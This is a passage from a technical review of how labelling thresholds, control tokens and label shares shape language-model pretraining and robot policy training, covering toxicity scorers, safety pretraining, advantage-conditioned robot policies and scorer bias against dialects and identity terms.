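As in the five-band example, a cut this strict also puts the bad token on text that is barely more toxic than average. The author who gave the 5% figure wrote that the models tended to produce toxic text after the bad token, but that with such cautious thresholds the token was "not bad all the time". The team had not systematically compared the model's abilities after the two tokens. A developer who wants a token that reliably marks toxic text, for instance to suppress it, would need a more lenient cut.

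Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without a token, which brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3 with a negligible increase in unwanted content. They suggest that text without tokens, such as GPT-3's samples, would otherwise be unlike the model's training data. The untagged sentences probably also help during generation, because in the toxicity task only the first sentence follows a token.

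### Scores and instructions as labels

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, also from 2023, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA labelled text with ordinary words instead of special tokens. They used larger models, mainly of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and scored the text with Perspective. Samples that scored 0.5 or more could get a toxic label, samples below 0.1 could get a non-toxic label, and those in between were left unlabelled.

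The experiments compared two kinds of label. One was a short piece of metadata, "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1". The number records only which threshold the sample passed, so a sample that scored 0.8 still got 0.5, although the paper describes this as adding the raw score. The other was an instruction picked at random from a small set, such as "This is a non-toxic post" or a request to complete the text in a toxic manner. Both kinds of label are binary, and samples that scored between the two thresholds got no label.

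About 4% of samples scored 0.5 or more (toxic), and 35% scored below 0.1 (non-toxic). Prabhumoye and colleagues left some samples in each group unlabelled so that the model would also see both kinds of text without a label. They labelled 90% of the toxic samples in both the metadata and instruction versions. They labelled 50% of the non-toxic samples in the metadata version and 90% in the instruction version. As a result, 79% of the training data had no label in the metadata version and 65% had none in the instruction version.

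The main measure, taken from RealToxicityPrompts, was the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Averaged over four models, putting the non-toxic instruction before each prompt lowered this chance by 61% compared with ordinary pretraining, and the metadata label lowered it by 54%. Filtering at 0.5, with fresh non-toxic text replacing what the filter removed, lowered it by only 17%. Accuracy on five standard language tests stayed about the same under every method. In a model of 8.3 billion parameters, the instruction lowered the chance from 35% to 11%. Most of the benefit depended on asking for non-toxic text, since the same model produced toxic text for 30% of prompts without the instruction.

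Worded instructions did better than numbers on these averages, but the advantage seems to have come from the number of labelled examples rather than the wording. The instruction version labelled nearly twice as many non-toxic samples. When Prabhumoye and colleagues raised the share labelled in the metadata version to the same 90% in their smallest model, the chance of a toxic continuation was 0.14, compared with 0.15 for instructions. However, the extra metadata labels made that model worse at recognizing offensive text in other people's writing.

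They also trained a small model on Perspective's actual scores, to two decimal places. This lowered the chance of toxic text by only 7%, while the two-valued metadata lowered it by 36% in the same comparison. (The paper's table puts the second figure at 50%, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but not its direction.)

The experiments all used labelling thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 but varied the share of eligible samples that got a label. The table shows the chance of a toxic continuation after the non-toxic instruction, for each share of the training set that carried that instruction.

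| Share with the non-toxic instruction | 357M parameters, 96M samples | 357M parameters, 150M samples | 1.3B parameters, 96M samples | 1.3B parameters, 150M samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 17.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 31.1% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Moving a threshold changes both what a label means and how often it appears in the training data. This design keeps the meaning fixed and changes only the frequency. The smaller model clearly needed more examples, while the larger one learned the label nearly as well from 3.8% of the data as from 31%, at least in the shorter training run. If that pattern holds for still larger models, they could learn a label well even when it is rare.

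Prabhumoye and colleagues did vary the threshold for filtering. In the smallest model, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 and then 0.35 reduced the probability of toxic text from 0.29 to 0.25 and then 0.23, with no clear loss on the language tests. Even with the strictest filter, the probability was well above the 0.15 achieved with the instruction. As in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, a single classifier both labelled the data and scored the output, although Prabhumoye and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores from their classifier, Perspective, agreed closely with human ratings.

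They also show that a score depends on how much text the classifier scores at a time. One document scored 0.085 as a whole, but its 2,000-character pieces averaged 0.205. With a threshold of 0.1, the document would be labelled non-toxic based on the whole-document score but left unlabelled based on the average. They therefore scored the exact 2,000-token samples on which the models trained. A published threshold is hard to reuse without knowing the length of text it applies to.

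The best-known commercial use of the method is in PaLM 2, Google's main language model in 2023, which Google reported training with toxicity control tokens. Korbak and colleagues mention it as follow-up work that got good results with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. But according to *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus that also reviews how companies document their data, Google named Perspective as the scorer and gave neither the threshold nor the unit of text. PaLM 2 is therefore evidence that a large developer found the tokens worth using, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold.

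### Larger experiments since 2025

More recent studies have trained models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. They vary many features of the labels, but none of the recent studies described here changes only the labelling threshold.

*Safety Pretraining* comes closest. It sets two thresholds on one harm scale and rewrites the text between them instead of labeling it. Its models have 1.7 billion parameters. Two scorers rate each text from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher score counts, so a text passes as safe only if both give it 0. Text that scores 0 stays as it is. A language model rewrites text that scores 1 to 3 with added context, and text that scores 4 or 5 supplies material for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

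The researchers tested these steps by fine-tuning each model on school mathematics problems, which can erode safety training, and then measuring how often it complied with harmful requests. A model pretrained on unaltered data complied with 38.8% of them. Keeping only text with a score of 0, the strictest cut available, raised the rate to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten text lowered it to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts about ethics lowered it to 20.0%. The strictest filter did worse than no filter on this measure, probably because the model had never learned to recognize harmful material. The later improvements came from replacing the filtered text with new text, so they don't show that a more lenient cut would also have lowered the rate.

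Combining the harmfulness tag with a search procedure at generation lowered the rate further, to about 8%. At each step, the search generates many possible continuations and discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. This is a percentile threshold applied to the model's own estimate of harm instead of the scorer's. Introducing the tag only in fine-tuning gave a rate of about 30%, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that late labels work less well. The researchers tried inserting the tag at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions in an unsafe segment, and 5% worked best. They did not vary the score at which a segment counts as unsafe.

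In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the labels fixed and changed when they first appeared. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text at first, then adding the tags, rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. Before any fine-tuning and with ordinary sampling, the models were safest when the additions came after 20% or 60%, and least safe when they never came. With the tag-avoiding search, starting at 0% worked best. Average scores on general tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2% and were highest with the earliest start. A later start also means fewer tagged examples, so the experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity. Still, it suggests that a developer who plans to use the tag at generation should introduce it early.

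Another line of work uses labels to make training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each page's web address before its text, then removes the addresses towards the end of training so that the model also works without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes the schedule as 90% of training with addresses and 10% without. This final stage has the same purpose as Korbak and colleagues' untagged 1%, but makes up a much larger share of training. Web addresses don't require a scorer or a threshold, but the same approach can use a quality score.

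In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) put the FineWeb-Edu score before each document when pretraining models of 1.5 billion parameters. The corpus contained only documents scoring 3 or higher, so rounding the score to a whole number left three labels. The rounded score had no benefit, with an average of 46.6 over nine tests compared with 46.7 for ordinary training. A score at least ten times finer raised the average slightly, to 47.3, and the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

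This result does not necessarily contradict Prabhumoye and colleagues, whose exact scores did much worse than two fixed values, because the two experiments measured different things. Fan and colleagues tested their models with an empty label, without requesting high-quality text, so they measured how much the labels had helped the models learn. Prabhumoye and colleagues measured how well a label steers the output. A detailed score may tell a model more about each document during training and still steer generation poorly, since few training examples share any exact value. The score's position also matters, since the average rose to 47.1 when Fan and colleagues moved the rounded score to the end of the document, where the model had to predict it.

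In the most elaborate successor, *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the good and bad tokens with labels for 844 features, each described in ordinary language. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the labelled text. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many components, most of them inactive at any moment. A separate part of the new model reads the labels, and the text can't alter them.

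Each feature still needs a threshold. Castillo and colleagues count a feature as present if its activation rises above zero anywhere in a segment of 128 tokens. This is very lenient because a single word can trigger the label for the whole segment. A feature that is rare among tokens can therefore be common among segments, and a label that applies to nearly every segment teaches the model very little. They address this by filtering the features and leaving the threshold at zero. They drop features that are active in more than half of all segments or in fewer than 0.001%, then merge similar features and allow at most 100 active ones per segment. This controls the share of text that gets each label, which a percentile threshold would do more directly. They do not vary the threshold in the main experiments.

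Castillo and colleagues also point out that a label of any kind can improve the model's predictions only if it carries information about the coming text that the earlier text doesn't already provide. If the previous five sentences are polite, a good token before the sixth adds little information, so training does little to make the model use it. They therefore spliced together pieces of different documents to make the earlier text less predictive of what came next, so that the labels would add more information.

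The resulting model followed requests for a given theme more strongly than Pythia, an older model of similar size, did under four steering methods applied after pretraining. In a stricter comparison at 400 million parameters, it also beat a conventional model trained on the same data. Both comparisons test the whole design, including the separate channel and the splicing, so they don't isolate the effect of having more labels. Labelling at this level of detail also takes a lot of computing power. The team labelled 54 billion tokens and repeated them over about nine passes, which kept labelling to between 5% and 10% of the computing budget. Labelling enough text to train without repetition would have taken about half as much computing power as pretraining. Relabelling the corpus to test another set of features therefore takes substantial computing power, whereas moving a cut on stored scores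 takes almost none until the next model has to be trained.

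## How the share of data labelled good affects learning

The threshold determines how many examples the model has to learn each label's token from. Korbak and colleagues labelled 5% of the data good for toxicity, so roughly 166 million of the 3.32 billion training tokens follow the good token if good and bad sentences are equally long. At 20 tokens a sentence, that is about 8 million good sentences and 158 million bad ones. A phrase that occurs in one in 100,000 sentences of each kind would appear about 80 times after the good token and 1,600 times after the bad one.

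A model learns how to respond to a control token only from examples that contain it, so a rare token takes longer to learn. Korbak and colleagues saw a similar delay when they added good and bad tokens to models pretrained without them. To soften the change, they set each new token's embedding to the average of the existing embeddings, plus a little noise. The models still became noticeably less capable and produced more unwanted content during the first 100 million tokens of further training. When 5% of the data is labelled good, only about 5 million of those tokens follow the good token. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the delay came from one token being rare, since both tokens were also new to the models.

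Dividing the data among more tokens may have a similar effect. The robot policies in *ExToken* use tokens that mark clusters of similar demonstrations rather than whether a demonstration is good or bad. Policies with three or six tokens performed about equally well, and those with ten performed slightly worse, perhaps because finer divisions make the behaviour after each token harder to learn.

Each example of a rare label is more informative, which partly compensates for its rarity. When 5% of sentences are labelled good, a model that ignores the labels loses 3 nats on every good sentence but only 0.05 nats on every bad one. Weighted by how often each label occurs, that is 0.15 nats per sentence from the good label and 0.05 from the bad, so 5% of the data accounts for three-quarters of what the model can gain by using the labels. This fits the NVIDIA experiments with worded instructions,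 in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned a label well from under 4% of the data, while a smaller one needed more.

The common label has plenty of examples, but the text after it is so similar to ordinary text that more training would teach the model almost nothing.

An uneven split can also affect generation directly. In Korbak and colleagues' method, the control tokens are part of the text that the model learns to predict, so a model with a 5% good share learns that a bad token comes before 95% of sentences. If neither token were blocked, the model would probably soon generate a bad token and continue with the kind of text that follows one. Korbak and colleagues prevented this in the toxicity task by blocking both tokens during generation. In the Python task, they blocked only the bad token, which let the model generate a good token before each new line, and then deleted the good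 tokens from the output.

### Imbalance in the labels and in the data

The good share differs from the *base rate* of a trait, which is how common the trait is in the data. Moving a toxicity threshold changes how many sentences get the bad token but not how much toxic text the data contains.

Consider two corpora of equal size, one in which 10% of sentences are insults and one in which 1% are, and a scorer that ranks every insult below every other sentence. A percentile threshold that labels the worst 10% bad gives both corpora the same number of bad examples. The bad token then means "insult" in the first corpus, but in the second, nine out of ten sentences with that token are harmless. A fixed threshold that labels only the insults bad keeps the token's meaning the same in both, but gives the second corpus a tenth as many bad examples. A developer who moves a method to cleaner data therefore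 has to choose between preserving the token's meaning and preserving the number of bad examples.

### A robot policy with an adjustable good share

Amin and colleagues directly set the share of data labelled good when training π*0.6, their robot policy. In pretraining, they choose each task's threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data gets the text "Advantage: positive", as estimated from a random sample of 10,000 data points. The 30% figure comes from the appendix. The main text instead puts the threshold at the "30% percentile" of predicted values, which would ordinarily leave 70% of the data above it. Two later teams that rebuilt the method both used the 70th percentile, which agrees with the appendix.

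The share then changes from stage to stage. When the team first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of a task, it labels every example positive, which worked slightly better than using the threshold. Because the label is always the same, it adds no information, and this stage is ordinary imitation. The model has already learned what "positive" means in pretraining. The robot then attempts the task many times, and the team generally sets the threshold so that about 40% of the data from each round of attempts is labelled positive.

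For folding T-shirts and shorts, only about 10% of the data is labelled good. The policy trained on demonstrations already succeeded nearly every time, but it was slow. The value function is based on the number of steps left until success, so when almost every attempt succeeds, the advantage mostly measures speed. Labelling 10% of the data good therefore in effect selects the fastest tenth of the robot's behaviour.

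Labelling a fixed share of actions positive, rather than all actions above a fixed advantage, also raises the standard as the robot improves. An action in the top 40% in one round may fall below the cutoff in the next. If the robot kept improving by a fixed measure, a fixed threshold would eventually label nearly all its actions positive, and the label would no longer distinguish better actions from worse ones.

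The team moved the threshold instead of using guidance to sharpen the label at generation, partly because guidance risks aggressive movements and partly because the threshold shapes what both parts of their model learn. One part produces continuous movements, and the other writes text and coded actions token by token. Guidance, as the team applies it, affects only the continuous movements.

On diverse laundry and espresso, adding the robot's own experience more than doubled *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. The finished policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except diverse laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, where success had little room to grow, throughput rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each. Box assembly throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice its original level after the second.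 In a separate test, each trial began with a shirt laid out so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the new policy folded it correctly 97% of the time.

These gains come from the whole method, including the new data, and the team reports no experiment that changes only the threshold. The team prefers moving the threshold because of its experience tuning the system, and it has published no figures for each setting. The 10% share is a sensible choice for a robot that is reliable but slow, though the results don't show whether 5% or 20% would have made it faster.

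A comparison on the same T-shirt task suggests that a policy can gain from the other 90% of the data, the actions below a strict cut, provided that a label marks them. *Advantage-weighted regression* trains on each action with a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage, so low-advantage actions count for very little. Given the same data, it reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were much slower than the conditioned one. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also fell far short of the conditioned policy, and the team had to restrict its updates tightly to keep training stable. The comparison slightly favoured both alternatives, since π*0.6 had collected the data while it was improving. However, the weighted policy started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so it differed from the conditioned policy in pretraining as well.

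### Corrections and missing labels

The real share of data labelled good differs from the share the threshold sets, partly because human corrections always count as positive. A correction begins when the robot is already in trouble, and recovering takes time, so the value function may well give it a low advantage even when it is the best action. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that interventions disrupt the task, vary in quality and do little to improve speed. They rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself.

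Where human corrections are common, labelling them all positive can affect the share of positive data more than the threshold does. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of up to 96 robots that learn from one another's attempts, used the π*0.6 method as a baseline. This baseline labelled data positive if it was above the 70th percentile of advantage or was recorded under human control. The paper gives the fraction of human-controlled frames in each batch, which allows a rough estimate of the actual positive share. The figures below assume that all recordings are equally long and that 30% of the remaining frames are above the threshold.

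| Task | Frames under human control | Estimated positive share |
|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 58% | 71% |
| Clothes folding | 46% | 62% |
| Phone charging | 29% | 50% |
| Stool assembly | 34% | 54% |
| Phone packaging | 41% | 59% |

Although the threshold looks strict, it therefore probably labelled at least half of the data positive. The positive label also came to mean something closer to "a person was driving" than to "better than usual".

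The baseline improved only modestly on the policy it started from, with average success over the five tasks rising from 81% to about 86%. On phone packaging, success fell from 79% to 75%. The high positive share may have contributed to these results, but so may several other differences from the original. The fleet study ran a single round of improvement, used a small separate value network for each task, and started from a policy that had never seen advantage labels.

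The other feature is *label dropout*, the random omission of labels, which guidance requires. Amin and colleagues apply it to 30% of examples. Their training objective adds a term for predicting actions without the label to a term for predicting them with it, and a multiplier sets the balance between the two. Dropout also replaces this multiplier, which they would otherwise have to tune. A 30% dropout rate gives the labelled term about 2.3 times the weight of the unlabelled term.

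The fleet study also used a rate of 0.3 but exempted human corrections. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a paper on a model for tabletop robots, describes applying the same rate to every positive example, including corrections, and leaving examples below the threshold unlabelled. The table shows how the training data divides in each case, excluding corrections.

| Setting | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | No label |
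|---|---|---|---|
| π*0.6, pretraining | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| π*0.6, most fine-tuning | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| π*0.6, T-shirts and shorts | 7% | 63% | 30% |
| *Meituan-Robotics-0* | 21% | 0% | 79% |

Dropout makes a rare label even rarer. In the T-shirt task, which used no corrections, "Advantage: positive" appeared during training on only 7% of the data the robot had collected.

### When the bad class itself is rare

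A lenient threshold leaves little text labelled bad, perhaps too little for the model to learn clearly what bad text has in common. The best evidence comes from an experiment without thresholds. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on more toxic text makes it easier to make the model civil afterwards.

A neural network represents many concepts as directions in a space of numbers, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. The team defined a concept's *entanglement* as its greatest overlap with any other concept, measured by the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions. A model can't easily suppress an entangled concept without damaging whatever overlaps with it. The team began with a toy model, training small networks with four dimensions on twelve patterns and varying how often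 some of the patterns appeared. The rare patterns were highly entangled with others, and their entanglement fell sharply as their share of the data grew.

They then pretrained models of about a billion parameters with the Olmo-1B design. They trained every model on the same amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, and added posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the data in steps of five points. To see how well the models represented toxicity, they trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activity to recognize text that people had judged toxic. These classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none. The average gain is small, but more of the model's components yielded highly accurate classifiers, and those components are the ones that matter for steering.

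*Steering* means shifting the activity of 30 such components away from toxicity while the model generates text. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on the models' continuations of prompts from the ToxiGen test set. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise indicates damage to its general ability.

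| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

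The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but much less toxic with it. Strong steering did more damage to it than to the clean model, but it was still less toxic when the damage was similar. With medium steering, it had a toxicity of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering had a toxicity of 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. The toxic data helped ordinary supervised fine-tuning far less, with toxicity falling only from 39.3 to 37.6. Steering worked best with 10% 4chan data and less well above that, though still better than on the clean model.

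This suggests that a bad class can be too rare for a model to represent cleanly, which is a reason to label bad text instead of filtering it out. The result is much weaker evidence about where to put a threshold, because Li and colleagues changed the text that the models read, whereas moving a threshold changes only the labels. Lowering a toxicity cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 gives the bad token many more examples, but it adds no toxic text, and most of the new examples are mild. The experiment therefore can't support a rule that bad labels should cover 10% of the data.

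The 10% figure also comes from experiments with one model size, about 20 billion tokens of clean text and a forum with a distinctive style, and Li and colleagues advise practitioners to find their own percentage. They trained models with NVIDIA's two labelling schemes for comparison but report only one result for each, so the effect of toxic data on a model trained with labels remains unknown.

### Correcting an imbalance

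A percentile threshold is the most direct remedy because it lets the developer choose the share labelled good. All three robotics teams use one. None reports results from varying only the share, so their choices show that a nominal share between 10% and 40% can work, but not that this range is best.

A percentile threshold labels a fixed share of the data good however poor the scores are, and labelling errors do more harm when the good class is small. Suppose a scorer flips 5% of labels at random. Wrong labels make up 7% of the positives if 40% of the data is truly good, but 32% if only 10% is. Labelling a smaller share good therefore requires a more accurate scorer.

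*SimPT* (2026), a study of robot training in simulation, shows how much label quality can matter for the π*0.6 method. The usual procedure trains the value function on the same recordings it later scores, so the function can partly memorize how they ended. *SimPT* instead divided the recordings into five parts, scored each part with a value function trained on the other four, and smoothed out rapid fluctuations in the predictions. The resulting policy succeeded in 24 of 25 test scenarios, compared with 18 for the standard policy. The test was small, but the new policy solved every scenario that the standard one had solved.

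*Resampling* keeps the threshold where it is and shows the model the rarer label more often. Ideally, this leaves the meaning of each token unchanged, because the proportions within each label stay the same. But to raise a 5% good share to half of a fixed training budget, a developer would have to repeat each good example ten times and drop almost half of the bad ones. By comparison, Korbak and colleagues' filtered model needed only four passes over its data. Resampling is also awkward with sentence-level labels, because good and bad sentences share documents and the model needs to read them in order.

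The fleet study offers the strongest evidence that sampling matters, but its own method has no good and bad labels to balance. It trains only on successful attempts and samples segments more often if they closely resemble the moments before recent failures. On phone packaging with 16 robots, this policy succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 64.2% when the team sampled all successes equally. The result shows the value of choosing relevant examples but leaves open whether equalizing two labels would help. Another training method in *Meituan-Robotics-0*, called CFG-DAgger, labels human corrections and demonstrations positive and the robot's replaced attempts negative, and samples them without rebalancing.

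*Loss weighting* multiplies the training penalty on examples with the rarer label. On average it has the same effect as resampling without repeating examples, but a few heavily weighted examples can make each update noisier. None of the experiments described so far tests it as a fix for label imbalance. The multiplier that Amin and colleagues replaced with dropout balances labelled against unlabelled predictions, not good against bad. The reward weighting that Korbak and colleagues tried depends on a sentence's score rather than on how common its label is.

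Label dropout that applies equally to both labels can't correct an imbalance either, because it leaves their ratio unchanged. It does give the model a separate way to represent ordinary data, so the common label no longer has to serve that purpose. There is little evidence for this benefit. Korbak and colleagues found a slight gain in general ability from leaving 1% of sentences unlabelled, and the robotics teams report no comparison of dropout rates.

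*Meituan-Robotics-0* omits the common label altogether, leaving data below its cut unlabelled. A "negative" label on 70% of the data carries little more information than no label would. But the unlabelled examples are then no longer representative of the dataset. Before corrections, about 11% of them come from above the cut, compared with 30% of all the data. Guidance therefore starts from a baseline somewhat worse than the robot's ordinary behaviour and pushes further away from it at the same nominal strength.

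## Borderline text and labelling errors near the threshold

Scorers make many of their mistakes on particular kinds of text, rather than evenly over the data as they would if they flipped labels at random. A model can learn these mistakes as readily as it learns the intended lesson.

### What collects near a toxicity cut

Swearing without insult is the simplest case. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* gives the example "I am tired of writing this stupid essay", which attacks nobody, yet Detoxify gives it a toxicity score of 99.70%. Without "stupid", the score falls to 0.05%. Unitary warns that text containing swear words or insulting words usually gets a high score whatever the writer's tone, even when the writer is being self-deprecating as a joke.

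Reclaimed slurs cause similar problems. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs) on sentences from web pages. Some of these systems flagged a review that praised a "baby dyke" character and a drag queen. Two linguistics students who judged 500 of the sentences would have kept that one. They would also have kept 16 sentences as first-person testimony. People often have to repeat abusive language, including slurs, to describe or condemn it.

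Medical writing can also be mislabelled. The toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus flagged a sentence about scraping skin off a wart to examine the blood clots inside, while the other three filters did not. Lists of sexual words flag sex education along with pornography. Dialect can raise a text's score because many raters don't know the dialect and mistake it for rudeness.

The meaning of other sentences depends on context. "I hope you get what you deserve" is kind after good news and hostile after a quarrel. Context also changes how people rate comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* found that replies to toxic comments were 2.5 times as likely as other replies to be rated toxic when raters saw each comment alone, and 3.4 times as likely when raters also saw the comment being answered.

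Which of these texts are borderline depends on the threshold. Many of them might score around 0.5. Nearly all of them score far above Korbak and colleagues' threshold of 0.00056, which puts them on the bad side, and the text close to that threshold is ordinary prose. Even the complaint about the essay without "stupid", which scores about 0.0005, would only just get the good token.

### Near-identical texts with opposite labels

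When sentences fall just above or just below a threshold for no identifiable reason, the same kinds of wording follow both tokens about equally often across millions of such sentences. The model's best prediction is then the same after either token. The model learns nothing from the labels near the threshold, but they do little harm.

In the essay example, the word "stupid" decides the label. If it follows "I am tired of writing this" 5% of the time in ordinary text, and every such sentence scores above the toxicity threshold, an ideal learner conditioned on the good token gives "stupid" a probability of zero in that position. It has learned to avoid the word rather than insults. To learn the difference, it would need examples in which "stupid essay" follows the good token and "you stupid man" follows the bad one, but a scorer that reacts to the word alone labels both as bad.

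Large language models make their own systematic errors when developers use them as scorers. *"You" Is Not Toxic* reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 labels "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that most human raters found harmless, Haiku flags 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, compared with 6% and 10% for a single human rater. Removing the comments Haiku flags would therefore make harmless comments with four or more "you"s 44% rarer relative to harmless comments with none. As an unintended result, a model trained on the remaining comments would probably address people less often.

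### The arithmetic of errors

Because toxic text is rare, the "bad" label is much less accurate than a scorer's error rates suggest. In this invented example, 200 of 10,000 sentences are toxic, and the developer tries two thresholds on the same scores.

| | Lenient cut | Strict cut |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences flagged | 180 of 200 (90%) | 198 of 200 (99%) |
| Benign sentences flagged | 490 of 9,800 (5%) | 2,940 of 9,800 (30%) |
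| Toxic share of the good set | 0.21% | 0.03% |
| Toxic share of the bad set | 27% | 6% |

Even the lenient threshold puts nearly three benign sentences in the bad set for every toxic one. The strict threshold reduces the share of toxic sentences in the good set by a factor of seven, but it flags 2,450 more benign sentences to catch 18 more toxic ones, about 136 for each. With the strict threshold, 94% of the text labelled with the bad token is benign.

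The threshold also changes how labelling errors affect different groups. Suppose benign sentences in two dialects have the same bell-shaped spread of scores, but the scorer rates dialect B as more toxic by 0.3 standard deviations on average. A lenient threshold that passes 98% of dialect A passes 96% of dialect B. The good set hardly changes, but a benign sentence in dialect B is twice as likely to be labelled bad. A strict threshold that passes 5% of dialect A passes only 2.6% of dialect B, which nearly halves B's share of the good set relative to A's, while the bad set contains almost all the sentences from both dialects. A stricter threshold therefore shifts the bias from the bad token to the good one, which is the token users ask for.

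### From the scorer's errors to the model's

Toxicity scorers can pick up such biases from accurate labels. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) described 1.8 million labelled news comments from the Civil Comments archive. Raters found 8% of all the comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. A scorer can therefore reduce its training error by treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

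Borkan and colleagues measured the effect in Perspective with simple test sentences. An early version gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a lower score than a toxic sentence without that word only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. A later version, trained with extra harmless examples, did so 91% of the time. When both sentences contained the word, even the early version ranked them correctly 98% of the time. So the early version would have worked well with a separate threshold for sentences containing the word, but not with one threshold for all sentences.

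Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, provided early evidence that language models inherit these errors. They applied four methods to the medium-sized GPT-2, all based on Civil Comments labels:

- further training on non-toxic comments only;
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity during generation;
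- GeDi, which combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on the labelled comments;
- generating ten continuations and returning the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

They then measured the model's *perplexity* on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Some tweets were in White-aligned English, some were versions of those tweets in African-American English, and some mentioned minority identities using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the identity tweets. Before any treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. This ratio rose to almost 400 as the team strengthened GeDi.

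Crowdworkers also compared the treated models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with the original model's. Every method reduced toxicity, but the continuations of African-American English were consistently worse, and all the treated models tended to change the subject. This fits the mathematics of the good token, because after an opening that a scorer tends to flag, text is most likely to get a good label if it moves to different language.

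Some of the damage came from the mismatch between news comments and tweets. The strength of GeDi is also not the same as the strictness of a threshold. Further training on non-toxic comments, the method closest to filtering, was the only one whose output crowdworkers did not rate as less fluent than the original model's. Xu and colleagues expected models with control codes to show the same bias but did not test one.

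More recent studies show that similar biases persist in the scorers. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American Language documents lower average scores, making them less likely to be kept. The paper estimates that documents in African American Language make up about 0.03% of FineWeb but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the subset that passed the educational cut. The dialect detector used for these estimates is unreliable, since native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents it flagged. An educational filter would also remove song lyrics and social media posts in any dialect. Still, a drop of about thirtyfold is large for a cut that keeps around 9% of the text.

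Stranisci and colleagues also found gaps for gender. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual words matched 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from Alibaba, flagged 68% and 44% respectively. The gaps were clearer for the word list and the guardrails than for the two filters that apply a threshold to a continuous score. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, but the team had chosen many sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the figure for all flagged text may be lower.

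*SLAyiNG* (2025) offers some counter-evidence from a one-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma. The model was worse at predicting queer slang terms whose example sentences had low quality scores, but its performance had no significant relationship with toxicity scores. This suggests that quality filters may do more than toxicity filters to keep such slang out of training data. It is only a correlation, though, and sentences with low quality scores may be harder to predict anyway. None of these three studies trained the same model with and without a scorer's labels, which would be a direct test. Xu and colleagues' experiments are therefore still the most direct evidence here that the errors pass from scorer to model.

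### Disagreement among raters and the double cut

The labels that a toxicity scorer learns from often come from a threshold too. Raters for Jigsaw's *Civil Comments* dataset chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". The dataset records the fraction of raters who found each comment toxic, and a comment is usually labelled toxic if that fraction is at least one half. A rater who answers "hard to say" therefore counts the same as one who answers "not toxic".

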